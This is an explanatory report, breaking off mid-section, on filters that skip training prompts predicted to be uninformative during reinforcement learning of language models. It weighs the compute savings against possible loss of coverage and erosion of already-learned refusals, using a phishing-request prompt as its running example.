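# What is lost when training prompts predicted to be uninformative are dropped: coverage and retained safety behaviors

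## How prompts are scored and dropped before training

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers prompts, and developers score the answers and adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this stage of training to improve the model at mathematics and code, and to shape which requests it refuses. Generating the answers takes much of the computation, yet many prompts produce no change in the model. To save computation, several research groups since 2025 have built filters that predict which prompts will be uninformative and skip them before the model generates any answers.

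Suppose a training prompt asks for a phishing email aimed at a bank's customers, and the developers want the model to refuse. At some step the model writes eight responses, and all eight refuse and earn full reward. The filter predicts the same result next time and leaves the prompt out of later batches. Training continues with algebra problems, coding tasks and the harmful requests that the model still gets wrong. The model may keep refusing the phishing request, but if it stops, the training loop won't detect the change because it no longer samples that prompt.

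### From a group of rollouts to a training signal

A rollout is one response sampled from the model to a training prompt. Training pipelines usually sample several rollouts per prompt in each step. These form a rollout group, whose size, G, is often 8 or 16. The pass rate, p, is the probability that a response from the current model earns the reward. For the phishing prompt, p is the probability that the model refuses, and for a harmless question that sounds alarming, it is the probability that the model answers properly. When a program or fixed rule checks each response, the training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

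Most of the filters assume a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO scores each rollout against the rest of its own group. The score is the rollout's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If seven of the eight responses to the phishing prompt refuse (reward 1) and one complies (reward 0), the mean is 0.875 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.35. Each refusal then gets an advantage of about +0.35, and the compliant response gets about −2.47, which is a strong correction.

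When all eight responses refuse, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to make the result zero instead of undefined. Such a prompt is a zero-variance prompt, and it contributes no reward gradient in GRPO. The same is true when all eight responses fail.

The original GRPO objective also includes a KL term, which penalizes the model for drifting from a fixed reference model. This penalty applies to every rollout, so a unanimous group still affects the update in pipelines that keep the term. Many reasoning pipelines drop it, and a unanimous group then contributes nothing to the update. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway.

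How often this happens depends on the pass rate. If the rollouts are independent, the chance that all G succeed is p^G and the chance that all G fail is (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a unanimous group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With G = 8, this comes to 0.8% at p = 0.5, 85% at p = 0.98 and 99% at p = 0.999. A model that complies with the phishing request once in fifty attempts will therefore refuse every time in most groups of eight, but about one group in seven will contain a failure that training could correct. If the model complies only once in a thousand attempts (p = 0.999), that falls to about one group in 125. A prompt counts as mastered when its rollouts were all correct at the last measurement, but a single group of eight does little to distinguish a failure rate of one in fifty from one in a thousand.

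*ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) shows that the squared advantages in a mixed group, one with both passes and failures, always sum to G − 1, whether the split is seven to one or four to four. Difficulty changes how often a prompt yields a mixed group, but not this measure of the group's signal. The expected signal is therefore proportional to the chance of a mixed group, which for G = 8 is 99.2% at a pass rate of 0.5 and 33.7% at 0.95. A filter that ranks prompts by this quantity will favor those with pass rates near the middle of the range and put mastered prompts near the bottom.

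### Filtering after the rollouts, and before them

*DAPO* uses a post-rollout filter, which later papers call dynamic sampling. The pipeline samples 16 responses to each prompt, scores them, drops every prompt whose responses were all right or all wrong, and draws new prompts until the batch is full. The filter is meant to keep the number of useful prompts per batch steady, because the effective batch otherwise shrinks as the model answers a growing share of prompts perfectly during training.

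Filtering prompts after rollout wastes the compute used to generate the discarded responses. In *Act Only When It Pays*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and found that late in the run only about 20% of prompts in a batch still gave mixed rewards. A post-rollout filter then has to generate about five times as many responses as it uses.

A predictive filter saves this compute by forecasting each prompt's outcome and skipping those it expects to be uninformative before any rollouts are generated. The two designs discard many of the same prompts, but only a post-rollout filter checks the model's current responses to them. Under that filter, the model still answers the phishing prompt from time to time. If one response in the new group complies, the group has mixed rewards, so the filter keeps it and the compliant response receives its large negative advantage.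 When a predictive filter skips the prompt, there are no new responses to check. Skipping loses no reward gradient if the forecast is correct, but if it is wrong, the model misses the correction and there is no evidence that it needed one.

### How the predictors work

Zheng and colleagues built the simplest of these predictors, GRESO, around a streak. For each prompt GRESO counts z, the number of most recent rollout groups in a row that were unanimous. It then skips the prompt with probability

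1 − p_e^z

where p_e is a base exploration probability. If p_e were 0.5, a prompt with one unanimous group behind it would face a 50% chance of being skipped at its next turn; after three in a row the chance would be 87.5%, and after five about 97%. A mixed group resets the streak to zero. Prompts that pass this test go on to the rollout stage, where GRESO still removes any group that proves unanimous.

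GRESO keeps separate values of p_e for prompts that the model always solves and prompts that it always fails. It adjusts each value by one percentage point per training iteration to hold the share of unanimous groups near a target. Zheng and colleagues set the targets at 8.3% for easy prompts and 16.7% for hard ones, on the intuition that a stronger model gains more from revisiting prompts it previously failed. A request that the model reliably refuses counts as easy, so the lower target applies to it.

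In the training record, over 90% of the zero-variance prompts in a given pass through the data had also been zero-variance in an earlier pass, so a prompt's streak of zero-variance passes is a good predictor of whether it will be zero-variance again. But about 20% of the prompts that had once been zero-variance later gave mixed rewards again, so the developers chose to skip prompts at random instead of deleting them outright. The project page for *Act Only When It Pays* describes a minimum exploration probability that applies to every prompt. The published formula contains no such constant, and p_e^z keeps shrinking toward zero as the streak grows.

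MoPPS (Model Predictive Prompt Selection) tracks an estimate of each prompt's pass rate instead of a streak. In *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give each prompt a Beta distribution, a curve over all possible pass rates between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two counts, roughly the successes and failures so far. Every prompt starts at Beta(1,1), which treats all pass rates as equally likely. If the model refuses the phishing prompt in all eight attempts, the prompt's curve becomes Beta(9,1), with a mean of 0.9. Even after this perfect score, the curve gives a 39% chance that the true pass rate is below 0.9.

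To fill a batch, MoPPS takes a random set of candidate prompts, draws one value at random from each candidate's curve, and selects the prompts whose draws fall closest to a target, typically 0.5. The randomness gives uncertain prompts an opening. An untried prompt has a 20% chance of drawing a value between 0.4 and 0.6. For the phishing prompt, after one perfect group, the chance is about 1%. Because the model changes during training, MoPPS also discounts old results. With s successes in the newest group, the success count α becomes

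λα + (1 − λ)α₀ + s

where α₀ is the starting count and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how long old evidence lasts; the failure count follows the same rule. The update runs only for prompts in the current batch. A prompt that stays out keeps the counts from its last visit, however long ago that was.

*Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) models how each prompt's state changes during training. The method, DPS, classes a prompt as fully unsolved, partially solved or fully solved. A group of rollouts reveals the prompt's current state exactly, but the state is hidden between the steps at which the prompt is sampled. DPS uses a hidden Markov model, in which a prompt's next state depends on its current one, and learns each prompt's transition probabilities as results arrive. At every step, it selects the prompts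 it predicts are most likely to be partially solved.

The transition table starts out uniform for a new prompt. After two perfect groups in consecutive steps, the forecast chance that the phishing prompt will be partially solved next time is about one in four, and further perfect groups lower it. While the prompt goes unselected, DPS passes its belief about the prompt through the transition table at each step, and the learned transition counts decay toward their uniform starting values. This makes the forecast less certain, so the prompt can rise in the ranking without any new observation. Mao and colleagues rely on this decay for any exploration, since the selection rule always takes the top-ranked prompts.

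GRESO, MoPPS and DPS all learn about a prompt by sampling that prompt. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* that this leaves rarely chosen prompts with stale estimates. Their method, GPS, shares evidence between prompts. It converts each prompt's text into an embedding and trains one small model on the entire history of the run. The small model compresses the recent history into a hidden variable that summarizes how capable the language model has become. It combines this variable with the embedding to forecast a pass rate, even for prompts the language model has never attempted. They argue mathematically that an ideal forecaster with access to the full history has an expected squared error no larger than that of a forecaster that sees only the prompt's own history, and that the error is smaller whenever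 the other prompts carry additional information.

In the running example, GPS could use the model's refusals of a dozen similar requests to predict that it will refuse the phishing prompt. If the model began to comply with similar requests, GPS could also predict that it might comply with this one, which a record of only the phishing prompt's past results cannot do. GPS also chooses its batch as a whole, balancing intermediate difficulty against diversity, and its developers say the diversity term is partly meant to preserve prompt coverage.

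Methods that learn from the training run have no data at its first step, so ThinkPrior, by Sha and colleagues, gets its initial estimates from another model. Before training begins, a smaller model, by default Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, answers every prompt 16 times. ThinkPrior gives the smaller model's pass rate on each prompt the weight of about four observations and uses it to set the starting Beta distribution for the model being trained. It then averages the chance of a mixed group over that distribution and selects the prompts with the highest averages.

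Prompts that the smaller model has already mastered start with very low scores. With G = 8, the starting score is about 0.89 if the smaller model succeeds on 8 of its 16 attempts, but about 0.001 if it succeeds on all 16. A harmful request that the smaller model always refuses would therefore start near the bottom of the ranking, before the model in training had answered it once. Only selected prompts receive new observations, so the estimate could go uncorrected for a long time. Sha and colleagues also prove that, of two prompts with the same estimated pass rate, the one with more evidence behind it scores higher, so uncertainty doesn't improve a prompt's chance of selection. In MoPPS, by contrast, random draws give the less familiar prompt some chance of being selected.

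DEPO, a more recent filter introduced in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), trains a small text encoder alongside the main model to predict pass rates from the prompts' text. It filters nothing for the first 100 steps, while the encoder learns, and then keeps only prompts with a predicted pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the discarded prompts would have produced mixed groups. The share can be large. For example, a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.85 falls outside the band, but 73% of its groups of eight would contain at least one failure. Rules for dropping prompts "predicted to be uninformative" therefore range from those that drop only prompts almost certain to produce unanimous groups to those that also drop many prompts the model still sometimes gets wrong.

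### Coverage and retained safety behavior

Dropping prompts can reduce coverage, which is how much of the intended range of requests the training prompts represent, both across categories and within them. If a pool of 1,000 prompts includes 100 about fraud, and the model has mastered 95 of those and half of the rest, a filter that drops every mastered prompt leaves 455 prompts, 5 of them about fraud. Fraud's share of the training set falls from 10% to about 1%. Coverage within the fraud category can shrink too, since the remaining five prompts might all be elaborate role-play scenarios, with no plainly worded requests.

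A retained safety behavior is a desired refusal, or a desired answer to a harmless request, that the model already produced before the training in question. The answers matter as much as the refusals. If a model correctly explains how to kill a stalled computer process, or how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, and later starts refusing such questions, it has lost a behavior worth keeping. A regression occurs when a reliable behavior becomes less reliable after further training.

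None of these filters distinguishes a retained safety behavior from a trivial sum. Suppose the pool also contains the prompt "What is 7 + 5?" and the model gets it right eight times out of eight. GRESO records a streak of one for both the sum and the phishing request, MoPPS stores Beta(9,1) for both, and DPS marks both as fully solved. These records don't include the prompt's subject or the harm a wrong response could do. GPS and DEPO process the text, but they use it to forecast pass rates, so they rate two prompts with equal forecasts as equally easy. The diversity term in GPS may favor a prompt for being unlike others, but it doesn't measure importance.

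This is reasonable for the purpose the filters serve. Their developers tested them on mathematics, number puzzles, logic and geometry, where each problem is one of thousands and a 2% failure rate lowers accuracy slightly. A 2% failure rate on requests for phishing emails means that someone who asks fifty times can expect to get one. Such a prompt also matters mainly as a sample of the many similar requests, worded differently, that the model will receive after release. The experiments included no refusals, so the effect of these filters on how the model handles such requests can only be extrapolated.

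### Four views of the cost

According to the first view, dropping mastered prompts loses almost nothing, because a group of responses that all get the same reward provides no reward gradient, and skipping it only saves computation. GRESO preserved accuracy with far fewer rollouts, which seems to confirm this.

Others hold that training on solved prompts still maintains the model's behavior, because it corrects occasional failures and may stop training on other prompts from eroding what the model has learned.

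A third position is that filtering changes the training objective, because the choice of prompts sets how much weight each kind of request gets. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) argues generally that a prompt sampler reshapes the objective, and *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) describes dynamic sampling as a bias toward a narrow band of mid-difficulty problems.

The last view is that safety prompts should be exempt from the filter, whatever its average effect, because a model that stops refusing harmful requests can do far more damage than one that stops getting sums right. A forecast of the training signal doesn't account for this difference.

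## The view that dropping these prompts costs almost nothing

Developers of predictive filters begin with the fact that a unanimous group adds no reward gradient in GRPO. If the filter skips such a group, the rest of the batch still updates the model in the same direction. The update may even be slightly larger, because many implementations average over every response in the batch, and a group that contributes only zeros lowers that average.

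### How often groups are unanimous

Dropping these prompts could save a lot of computation because zero-variance groups, in which the rollouts are all right or all wrong, are common. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of a standard GRPO run on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per group. Of 16,882 logged steps, 9,922 (58.77%) produced zero-variance groups. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late, and these groups used more than 46 million tokens. The figures combine all-right and all-wrong groups, so they don't give the share of mastered prompts.

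The proportion of uninformative prompts can be higher still. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to call outside programs with the right arguments. Only about 20% of their prompts gave mixed rewards, both in single-turn tasks with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and in multi-turn conversations with Qwen3-4B. They had already discarded from the single-turn data every prompt that an earlier model got right twice or wrong twice. They filter during training because a filter applied once beforehand can't account for how the model changes.

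### What the filters save

In Qu and colleagues' tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, GPS, the filter that shares evidence between prompts, chose its batch and updated its predictor in about 1.6 seconds. Generating responses for one batch took about 290 seconds per step, and updating the model took about 610 seconds. Dynamic sampling, the post-rollout filter from *DAPO*, generated about 3.6 times as many responses to fill a batch of the same size, which took over 17 minutes.

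The table compares GPS and DPS with uniform sampling, which picks prompts at random, and with dynamic sampling. Accuracy is the average over the same five mathematics benchmarks, and the hours cover the whole training run. The models are versions of Qwen that DeepSeek trained on its R1 model's outputs. DeepScaler is a set of about 40,000 competition problems.

| Filter, model size and training data | Uniform sampling | Predictive filter | Dynamic sampling |
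|---|---|---|---|
| GPS, 1.5B, DeepScaler | 54.9%, 16 h | 56.5%, 16 h | 56.5%, 30 h |
| GPS, 7B, DeepScaler | 65.5%, 40 h | 67.4%, 49 h | 67.0%, 77 h |
| DPS, 1.5B, MATH | 48.6%, 27 h | 52.1%, 32 h | 52.0%, 89 h |
| DPS, 7B, MATH | 59.3%, 30 h | 63.1%, 39 h | 62.4%, 73 h |

Qu and colleagues report that GPS trains 1.4 to 2.0 times faster than uniform sampling, measured in training steps. In hours, a full run with GPS took as long as one with uniform sampling or somewhat longer, partly because the better-trained models wrote longer responses. But compared with dynamic sampling, GPS cut training time by 28% to 47% and used up to 69% fewer rollouts for about the same accuracy.

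Qu and colleagues found that MoPPS came within about 0.2 percentage points of dynamic sampling on MATH with a quarter of the rollouts. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, MoPPS needed 21% of dynamic sampling's rollouts and trained up to about 1.8 times faster than uniform sampling. Mao and colleagues report that DPS typically matched or beat dynamic sampling with less than 30% of its rollouts.

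These results are less independent than they look. The papers on GPS, MoPPS and DPS share four authors, and the MoPPS and DPS papers give identical MATH scores for uniform and dynamic sampling, to two decimal places, so they appear to share one set of baseline runs. The uniform runs on MATH got worse during training, which both teams attribute to entropy collapse, a loss of variety in the model's responses, so some of the advantage over uniform sampling comes from avoiding that failure. When Qu and colleagues reran MoPPS on DeepScaler for the GPS paper, it beat uniform sampling by only about half a point.

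All three filters also replace the prompts they drop with ones of medium difficulty, so a gain from the replacements could hide a loss from the omissions. Mao and colleagues ran a narrower comparison with History Resampling, which excludes a prompt once all its responses in an epoch (one pass through the training data) are correct. With the same number of rollouts as uniform sampling, its average score was 49.2% against 48.6% for the smaller model and 60.4% against 59.3% for the larger, so leaving out solved prompts didn't lower the average in these runs. Mao and colleagues add that fully solved prompts are often rare in the early and middle stages of training, so the method may have had little to exclude for much of the run.

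Qu and colleagues also tested their 7B models outside the training subject, on three sets of general reasoning questions: MMLU-Pro, ARC-Challenge and GPQA. The average score was 48.6% before training, 47.1% after mathematics training with uniform sampling and 51.5% after mathematics training with GPS. This is some evidence that concentrating on informative mathematics prompts does not harm other abilities more than uniform sampling does.

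### Evidence that solved prompts stay solved

The arithmetic of a unanimous group applies to only one step, so a filter that leaves a prompt out for many steps also relies on the model continuing to solve it. Liu and colleagues tested this by following prompts from epoch to epoch. Across most of training, if a prompt's rollouts were all correct in one epoch, the probability that they would all be correct in the next was above 0.8 for single-turn tasks and above 0.9 for multi-turn tasks. They conclude that recently solved prompts "can be safely filtered", and their filter skips any prompt whose rollouts were all correct in the previous one or two epochs.

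By the same figures, up to one in five solved single-turn prompts, and up to one in ten multi-turn ones, could produce at least one wrong response at the next measurement. Many of those groups would have contained both correct and wrong responses, giving the model a correction to learn from. The whole gap could be due to the resampling effect, in which prompts chosen for a perfect score do worse when sampled again even though the model hasn't changed. For example, a prompt with a constant pass rate of 97.2% yields eight correct responses out of eight only about 80% of the time.

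Liu and colleagues also had to sample a solved prompt again to find out whether it was still solved, so their retention probabilities most likely describe prompts that stayed in training, where any failure in a mixed group would have led to a correction. A prompt that the filter leaves out gets no such correction. The runs were also short. Single-turn tasks ran for ten epochs and multi-turn tasks for four, so a multi-turn prompt solved in the first epoch had at most three later epochs in which to fail. The GPS runs lasted roughly one pass through the data. Slow erosion of omitted behavior would be hard to see over such periods.

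Liu and colleagues reached the accuracy of ordinary GRPO 1.7 times faster on single-turn tasks and 2.6 times faster on multi-turn tasks. They combined the filter with a second technique, which updates the model on only the most contrasting rollouts in each group. They don't report separate speedups for each technique, but they found that the second could hurt performance on single-turn tasks, which suggests that the filter produced most of the 1.7-fold speedup.

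The training method ReNCE (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) makes the best responses in each group more likely by contrasting them with the rest. It permanently removes a prompt from the training pool once more than 80% of the prompt's rollouts are correct. With eight rollouts, seven correct responses in a single group are enough. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.7 would meet that standard in about a quarter of its groups, so the rule can remove prompts that the model still fails fairly often.

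A Qwen3-4B model trained with ReNCE nevertheless averaged 63.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 61.8% for DAPO and 60.3% for GRPO. Zhang and Stratos call permanent removal "sufficient in our setting", but they didn't compare ReNCE with and without it, so the effect of removal on these scores is unknown.

Zhang and Stratos also tested a restriction that admits a prompt to the batch only if at least half its rollouts are wrong. Compared with dropping only zero-variance prompts, this raised ReNCE's average from 58.9% to 63.0% but lowered DAPO's from 61.8% to 61.5%. The DAPO result is more relevant to the filters in question because DAPO is a form of GRPO. Groups with five, six or seven correct responses out of eight provide a reward gradient, yet discarding them made almost no difference to DAPO's average. Scores on individual tests changed more. On problems from AIME, an American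 mathematics competition, DAPO's score rose from 35.8% to 43.3% on the 2025 set and fell from 49.2% to 44.2% on the 2024 set. They report standard deviations of 6.6 to 9.6 points for the main methods' averages, so differences of this size are uncertain.

### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on the forecasts being correct, and partial evidence suggests that they usually are. Mao and colleagues found that about 90% of the prompts DPS chose gave mixed rewards in many tasks. They also checked 256 rarely sampled prompts at each step of a Countdown run and found the forecasts only slightly less accurate than for random prompts. They suggest that rarely sampled prompts are mostly very easy or very hard, which makes them easier to predict. For MoPPS, the rank correlation between predicted and observed pass rates was above 0.5, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. That is accurate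 enough to help choose a productive batch, but errors on individual prompts are still possible. Qu and colleagues warn that a predictor trained on the prompts it selects can become biased toward them, which is why GPS includes a diversity term.

Skipping a prompt loses almost nothing only if the prompt also has no useful KL term. If the reference model refuses the phishing request, the KL penalty discourages the model in training from drifting away from that refusal, even when every reward is the same. Qu and colleagues switched the penalty off in their GPS experiments, and Liu and colleagues did the same, so skipping a prompt in those runs removed no KL term. Their results don't show what would be lost by skipping prompts in a pipeline that keeps the penalty.

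Some training methods can also get a signal from a unanimous group. EP-GRPO, which Yu and colleagues propose, does so by measuring how far the model's word choices have moved from the reference model's. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, compares rewards with a learned estimate instead of a group average, so equal rewards don't automatically cancel. MoPPS still helped with PPO, raising accuracy on Countdown from 62.3% to 69.1% with one response per prompt. The practical case for choosing prompts by difficulty is therefore somewhat broader than the zero-gradient argument, at least for puzzles.

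Finally, the benchmarks have to represent the behavior that developers care about. The tests cover a narrow range:

| Method | Source | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Qu and colleagues | Mathematics, Countdown | Mathematics, Countdown, general reasoning |
| MoPPS | Qu and colleagues | Mathematics, Countdown, geometry with images | Mathematics, Countdown, geometry with images |
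| DPS | Mao and colleagues | Mathematics, Countdown, geometry with images | Mathematics, Countdown, geometry with images, general reasoning |
| Tool-calling filter | Liu and colleagues | Single-turn and multi-turn tool calls | Tool calls, common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness |
| ReNCE | Zhang and Stratos | Mathematics | Mathematics |

None of these tests measured whether a model refuses harmful requests or answers harmless ones that sound alarming. The closest results come from Liu and colleagues. Their trained Qwen3-4B scored 37.0% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, compared with 36.7% before training. On tool-calling requests for which no available tool was relevant, its score rose from 74% to 92%. Declining to call a tool is a little like refusing a request, but it involves no judgment about harm. Both results compare the model before and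 after training, without a comparison run that kept all the prompts, so they can't isolate the effect of skipping some.

The developers' statements about risk go further than this evidence. Qu and colleagues write that GPS poses no societal or ethical risks beyond those inherent to language models, because it works only through data selection and optimization and doesn't directly alter the model's outputs. Mao and colleagues say their methods add no ethical risks beyond those of standard fine-tuning. Neither team tested these claims on safety prompts, and the choice of training data can change a model's outputs indirectly. Liu and colleagues are more cautious and recommend that future work pair better tool-calling with rigorous safety evaluation.

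## The view that solved prompts still hold behavior in place

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update computed from algebra problems can also change how it responds to a request for a phishing email, even if training skips that request. Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPO*, argue that a model's responses to solved prompts can drift because those prompts provide no gradient to anchor them. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, propose regular review of solved prompts for the same reason.

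The concern is older than GRPO. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2019), Toneva and colleagues tracked individual images while a network learned to classify them. They counted a forgetting event whenever the network got an image wrong after getting it right. These events were common, even though the images stayed in the training set. But some images were never forgotten, and removing many of these barely lowered the network's accuracy. Some solved examples are therefore safe to drop, but they are hard to identify from only one or two perfect groups.

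### How other prompts change a pass rate

Let q be the model's pass rate on the phishing prompt, and suppose the filter has left that prompt out of the batch. The gradient ∇q is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises q fastest. If training moves the parameters by ηu, where η is the step size and u is the update computed from the batch, then

change in q ≈ η (∇q · u)

The dot is the inner product, which is positive if the two directions broadly agree, negative if they conflict and zero if they are at right angles. The approximation is first-order, so it ignores terms in η² and higher powers. The phishing prompt contributed nothing to u, but its pass rate still changes unless the inner product is zero.

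In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) derive the same relation for single responses. If training updates the model on one response with advantage A, the log-probability of a response to a different prompt changes by about ηKA, where K is the inner product of the two responses' log-probability gradients. Positive inner products can help, as when practice at refusing one kind of fraud might strengthen refusals of another. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "negative interference" for cases where training on some problems makes correct responses to others less likely.

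### Nearly solved and fully solved prompts

The same mathematics limits how far one update can move a solved prompt. The gradient of a response's log-probability is called the score function. Its average over the model's own responses is zero, because the probabilities of all possible responses must always sum to one. The gradient of the pass rate is the average of reward times score, which therefore equals the covariance of the two. A covariance can't exceed the product of the standard deviations, so

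size of ∇q ≤ √(q(1 − q)) × spread of the score

The square root is the standard deviation of a reward that is either 0 or 1. The spread is the largest standard deviation of the score in any direction. The table shows how the reward factor shrinks as the pass rate rises. It also gives the chance that all eight rollouts in a group are correct.

| Pass rate q | √(q(1 − q)) | Chance of eight correct out of eight |
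|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 43% |
| 0.98 | 0.14 | 85% |
| 0.999 | 0.03 | 99% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a related bound that doesn't depend on the spread of the score. The size of a prompt's expected gradient is at most a constant times the response length, a measure of the network's sensitivity to its parameters, and the 2/3 power of the reward's standard deviation. They wanted to explain why models learn so slowly from prompts whose responses almost always receive the same poor reward, but the theorem holds at any average reward, so it applies equally to prompts whose responses almost always receive the same good one.

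At q = 1 the pass rate can't rise any further, so its gradient is zero. An update can still lower it, but only through second-order terms, so halving the step size cuts the drop to about a quarter. If a prompt's pass rate is 0.98, an update can lower it at first order.

These bounds apply to a single step, and the limit loosens as a prompt's pass rate falls. Suppose, for simplicity, that training can change only the log-odds of refusing, ln(q/(1 − q)), and that every update lowers them by 0.01. The odds of a failure then grow by about 1% per step. At a pass rate of 0.98, the failure rate doubles from 2% to about 4% in 70 steps. At 0.999, the first step lowers the pass rate by only about a twentieth as much, but the failure rate still reaches about 1% after 230 steps and 9% after 460. Assuming that every update pushes the same way is pessimistic, but the example shows that a high pass rate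 can delay a loss without preventing it.

The bound partly supports developers of predictive filters, because the prompts they can most safely forecast as unanimous are also the hardest to shift in a single step. But a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 would look mastered after 43% of its groups, even though its limit on a single-step shift is still 60% of the maximum. Those who defend keeping solved prompts are therefore right that many prompts with perfect records can still shift. Without a KL penalty, however, keeping a solved prompt helps only once one of its groups contains a failure.

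### Whether the updates push the wrong way

The bound does not determine the sign of the inner product, so experiments have to determine it. The available experiments, in mathematics and question answering, give conflicting results.

Nguyen and colleagues trained 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Before training, they collected four responses to each problem from the original model. As training went on, the model became less likely to produce the correct ones. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose, but the chance of finding at least one correct solution in 256 attempts fell below the original model's after about 300 steps.

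This is evidence of interference, but it doesn't show that models get worse at solved prompts. A model can switch from one correct solution to another, just as it can reword a refusal while still refusing every time. Nguyen and colleagues also found that training favored problems the original model already solved often, at the expense of those it rarely solved, which would tend to protect mastered prompts.

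*ReSI-Math* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL models, which handle both images and text, on one problem at a time. In one case, renewed training on a single problem raised its score from 11 correct out of 16 to 16 out of 16, but the score on a family of problems that the model had already mastered fell from 64 out of 64 to 23 out of 64. That drop is far too large for the resampling effect to explain, so later training can degrade performance even on problems with a perfect record over 64 attempts. However, training on one problem at a time is an extreme setting. In an ordinary batch, dozens or hundreds of prompts contribute to each update, and their effects on any one solved prompt may partly cancel.

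Other papers have measured little direct conflict between gradients. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) compares the gradients of correct and incorrect rollouts, both within a prompt and across the whole batch, and reports little interference. But it set out to explain why models fail to learn certain prompts, not whether they retain solved ones. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) tracks gradients from mathematics and question answering while one model trains on both. The two subjects' gradients stayed nearly perpendicular throughout, yet mathematics performance later dropped. The paper concludes that conflict between the full gradients can't entirely explain the drop, and looks for the damage in the parts of the network that both subjects use. Near-zero average conflict between two subjects can therefore hide harm to particular prompts.

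Keeping easy prompts can also slow learning on hard ones. In *POPE* (2026), a model trained on an easy problem together with an unrelated hard one kept improving on the easy problem while progress on the hard one stalled. The easy problem still provided a reward gradient, so we can infer little from this result about unanimous groups. But once the model starts to fail on a solved prompt, that prompt rejoins training and competes with the others for influence over the shared parameters.

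### Solved prompts and the KL penalty

Solved prompts can also restrain drift before any failure appears, provided that training keeps the KL penalty. The objective for each prompt is then

average reward − β × KL(current model, reference model)

where KL is the divergence between the two models' distributions of responses to that prompt, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Skipping the phishing prompt removes its share of this restraint. The prompts still in the batch continue to restrain the shared parameters, but the penalty no longer checks the model's responses to the phishing request itself.

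*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tests this effect on 190 MATH problems, each of which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had answered either correctly or wrongly in all 512 sampled responses. The researchers trained the model on these problems using GRPO, with a default β of 0.001, and tracked its advantages, KL divergence and accuracy. The advantages vanished, so the KL penalty dominated the update. The researchers conclude that such prompts mainly limit how far the model moves and do not drive improvement.

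The experiment confirms where the update comes from, but it is weak evidence that solved prompts prevent forgetting. The 190 problems mixed solved prompts with hopeless ones, and the model apparently trained on them alone. With no other prompts pushing the model away from the reference, the penalty had almost no drift to counteract. Testing whether solved prompts limit drift would require adding them to a batch of informative prompts and comparing the drift with and without them.

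The penalty may also be too weak to matter much at this setting. In the simple case where training can change only the log-odds of refusing, if the pass rate has fallen from 0.999 in the reference model to 0.98 and β is 0.001, the penalty's pull back toward refusal is several hundred times weaker than the average reward correction from groups of eight. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that KL regularization fails to prevent the interference they observed. Recipes with no KL term, such as DAPO's, have no such penalty to lose when they drop a unanimous group.

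*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that reinforcement learning lowered the scores of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, on several public language benchmarks, including question answering and translation. To counter this, OpenAI mixed updates on the original pretraining text into the reinforcement learning updates. This reduced the drops in score but didn't remove all of them, and it worked better than raising the KL coefficient.

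InstructGPT is a precedent for revisiting old material to preserve old abilities, but it revisited pretraining text, which provides a gradient whenever the model gives the actual next word a probability below 1. A solved prompt provides no reward gradient in GRPO when every response in the group gets the same reward, even if many other wordings were also likely. Rehearsing solved prompts in the same way would require a different training signal.

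### Drawing a signal from unanimous groups

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, propose such a signal. Their method, RL-ZVP, trains on mixed groups exactly as GRPO does. When every response in a group earns the same reward, RL-ZVP gives each token (a word or piece of a word) its own advantage:

- α × H, if all the responses are correct
- −α × (H_max − H), if all the responses are wrong

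H is the entropy of the model's choice at that token, which is high when several tokens were plausible and near zero when one was almost certain. H_max is the highest entropy in the response, and α is a scaling factor, usually 0.1. In a correct response, the largest rewards go to the tokens where the model was least certain. In a wrong response, those tokens receive the smallest penalties, so the model can still explore other paths.

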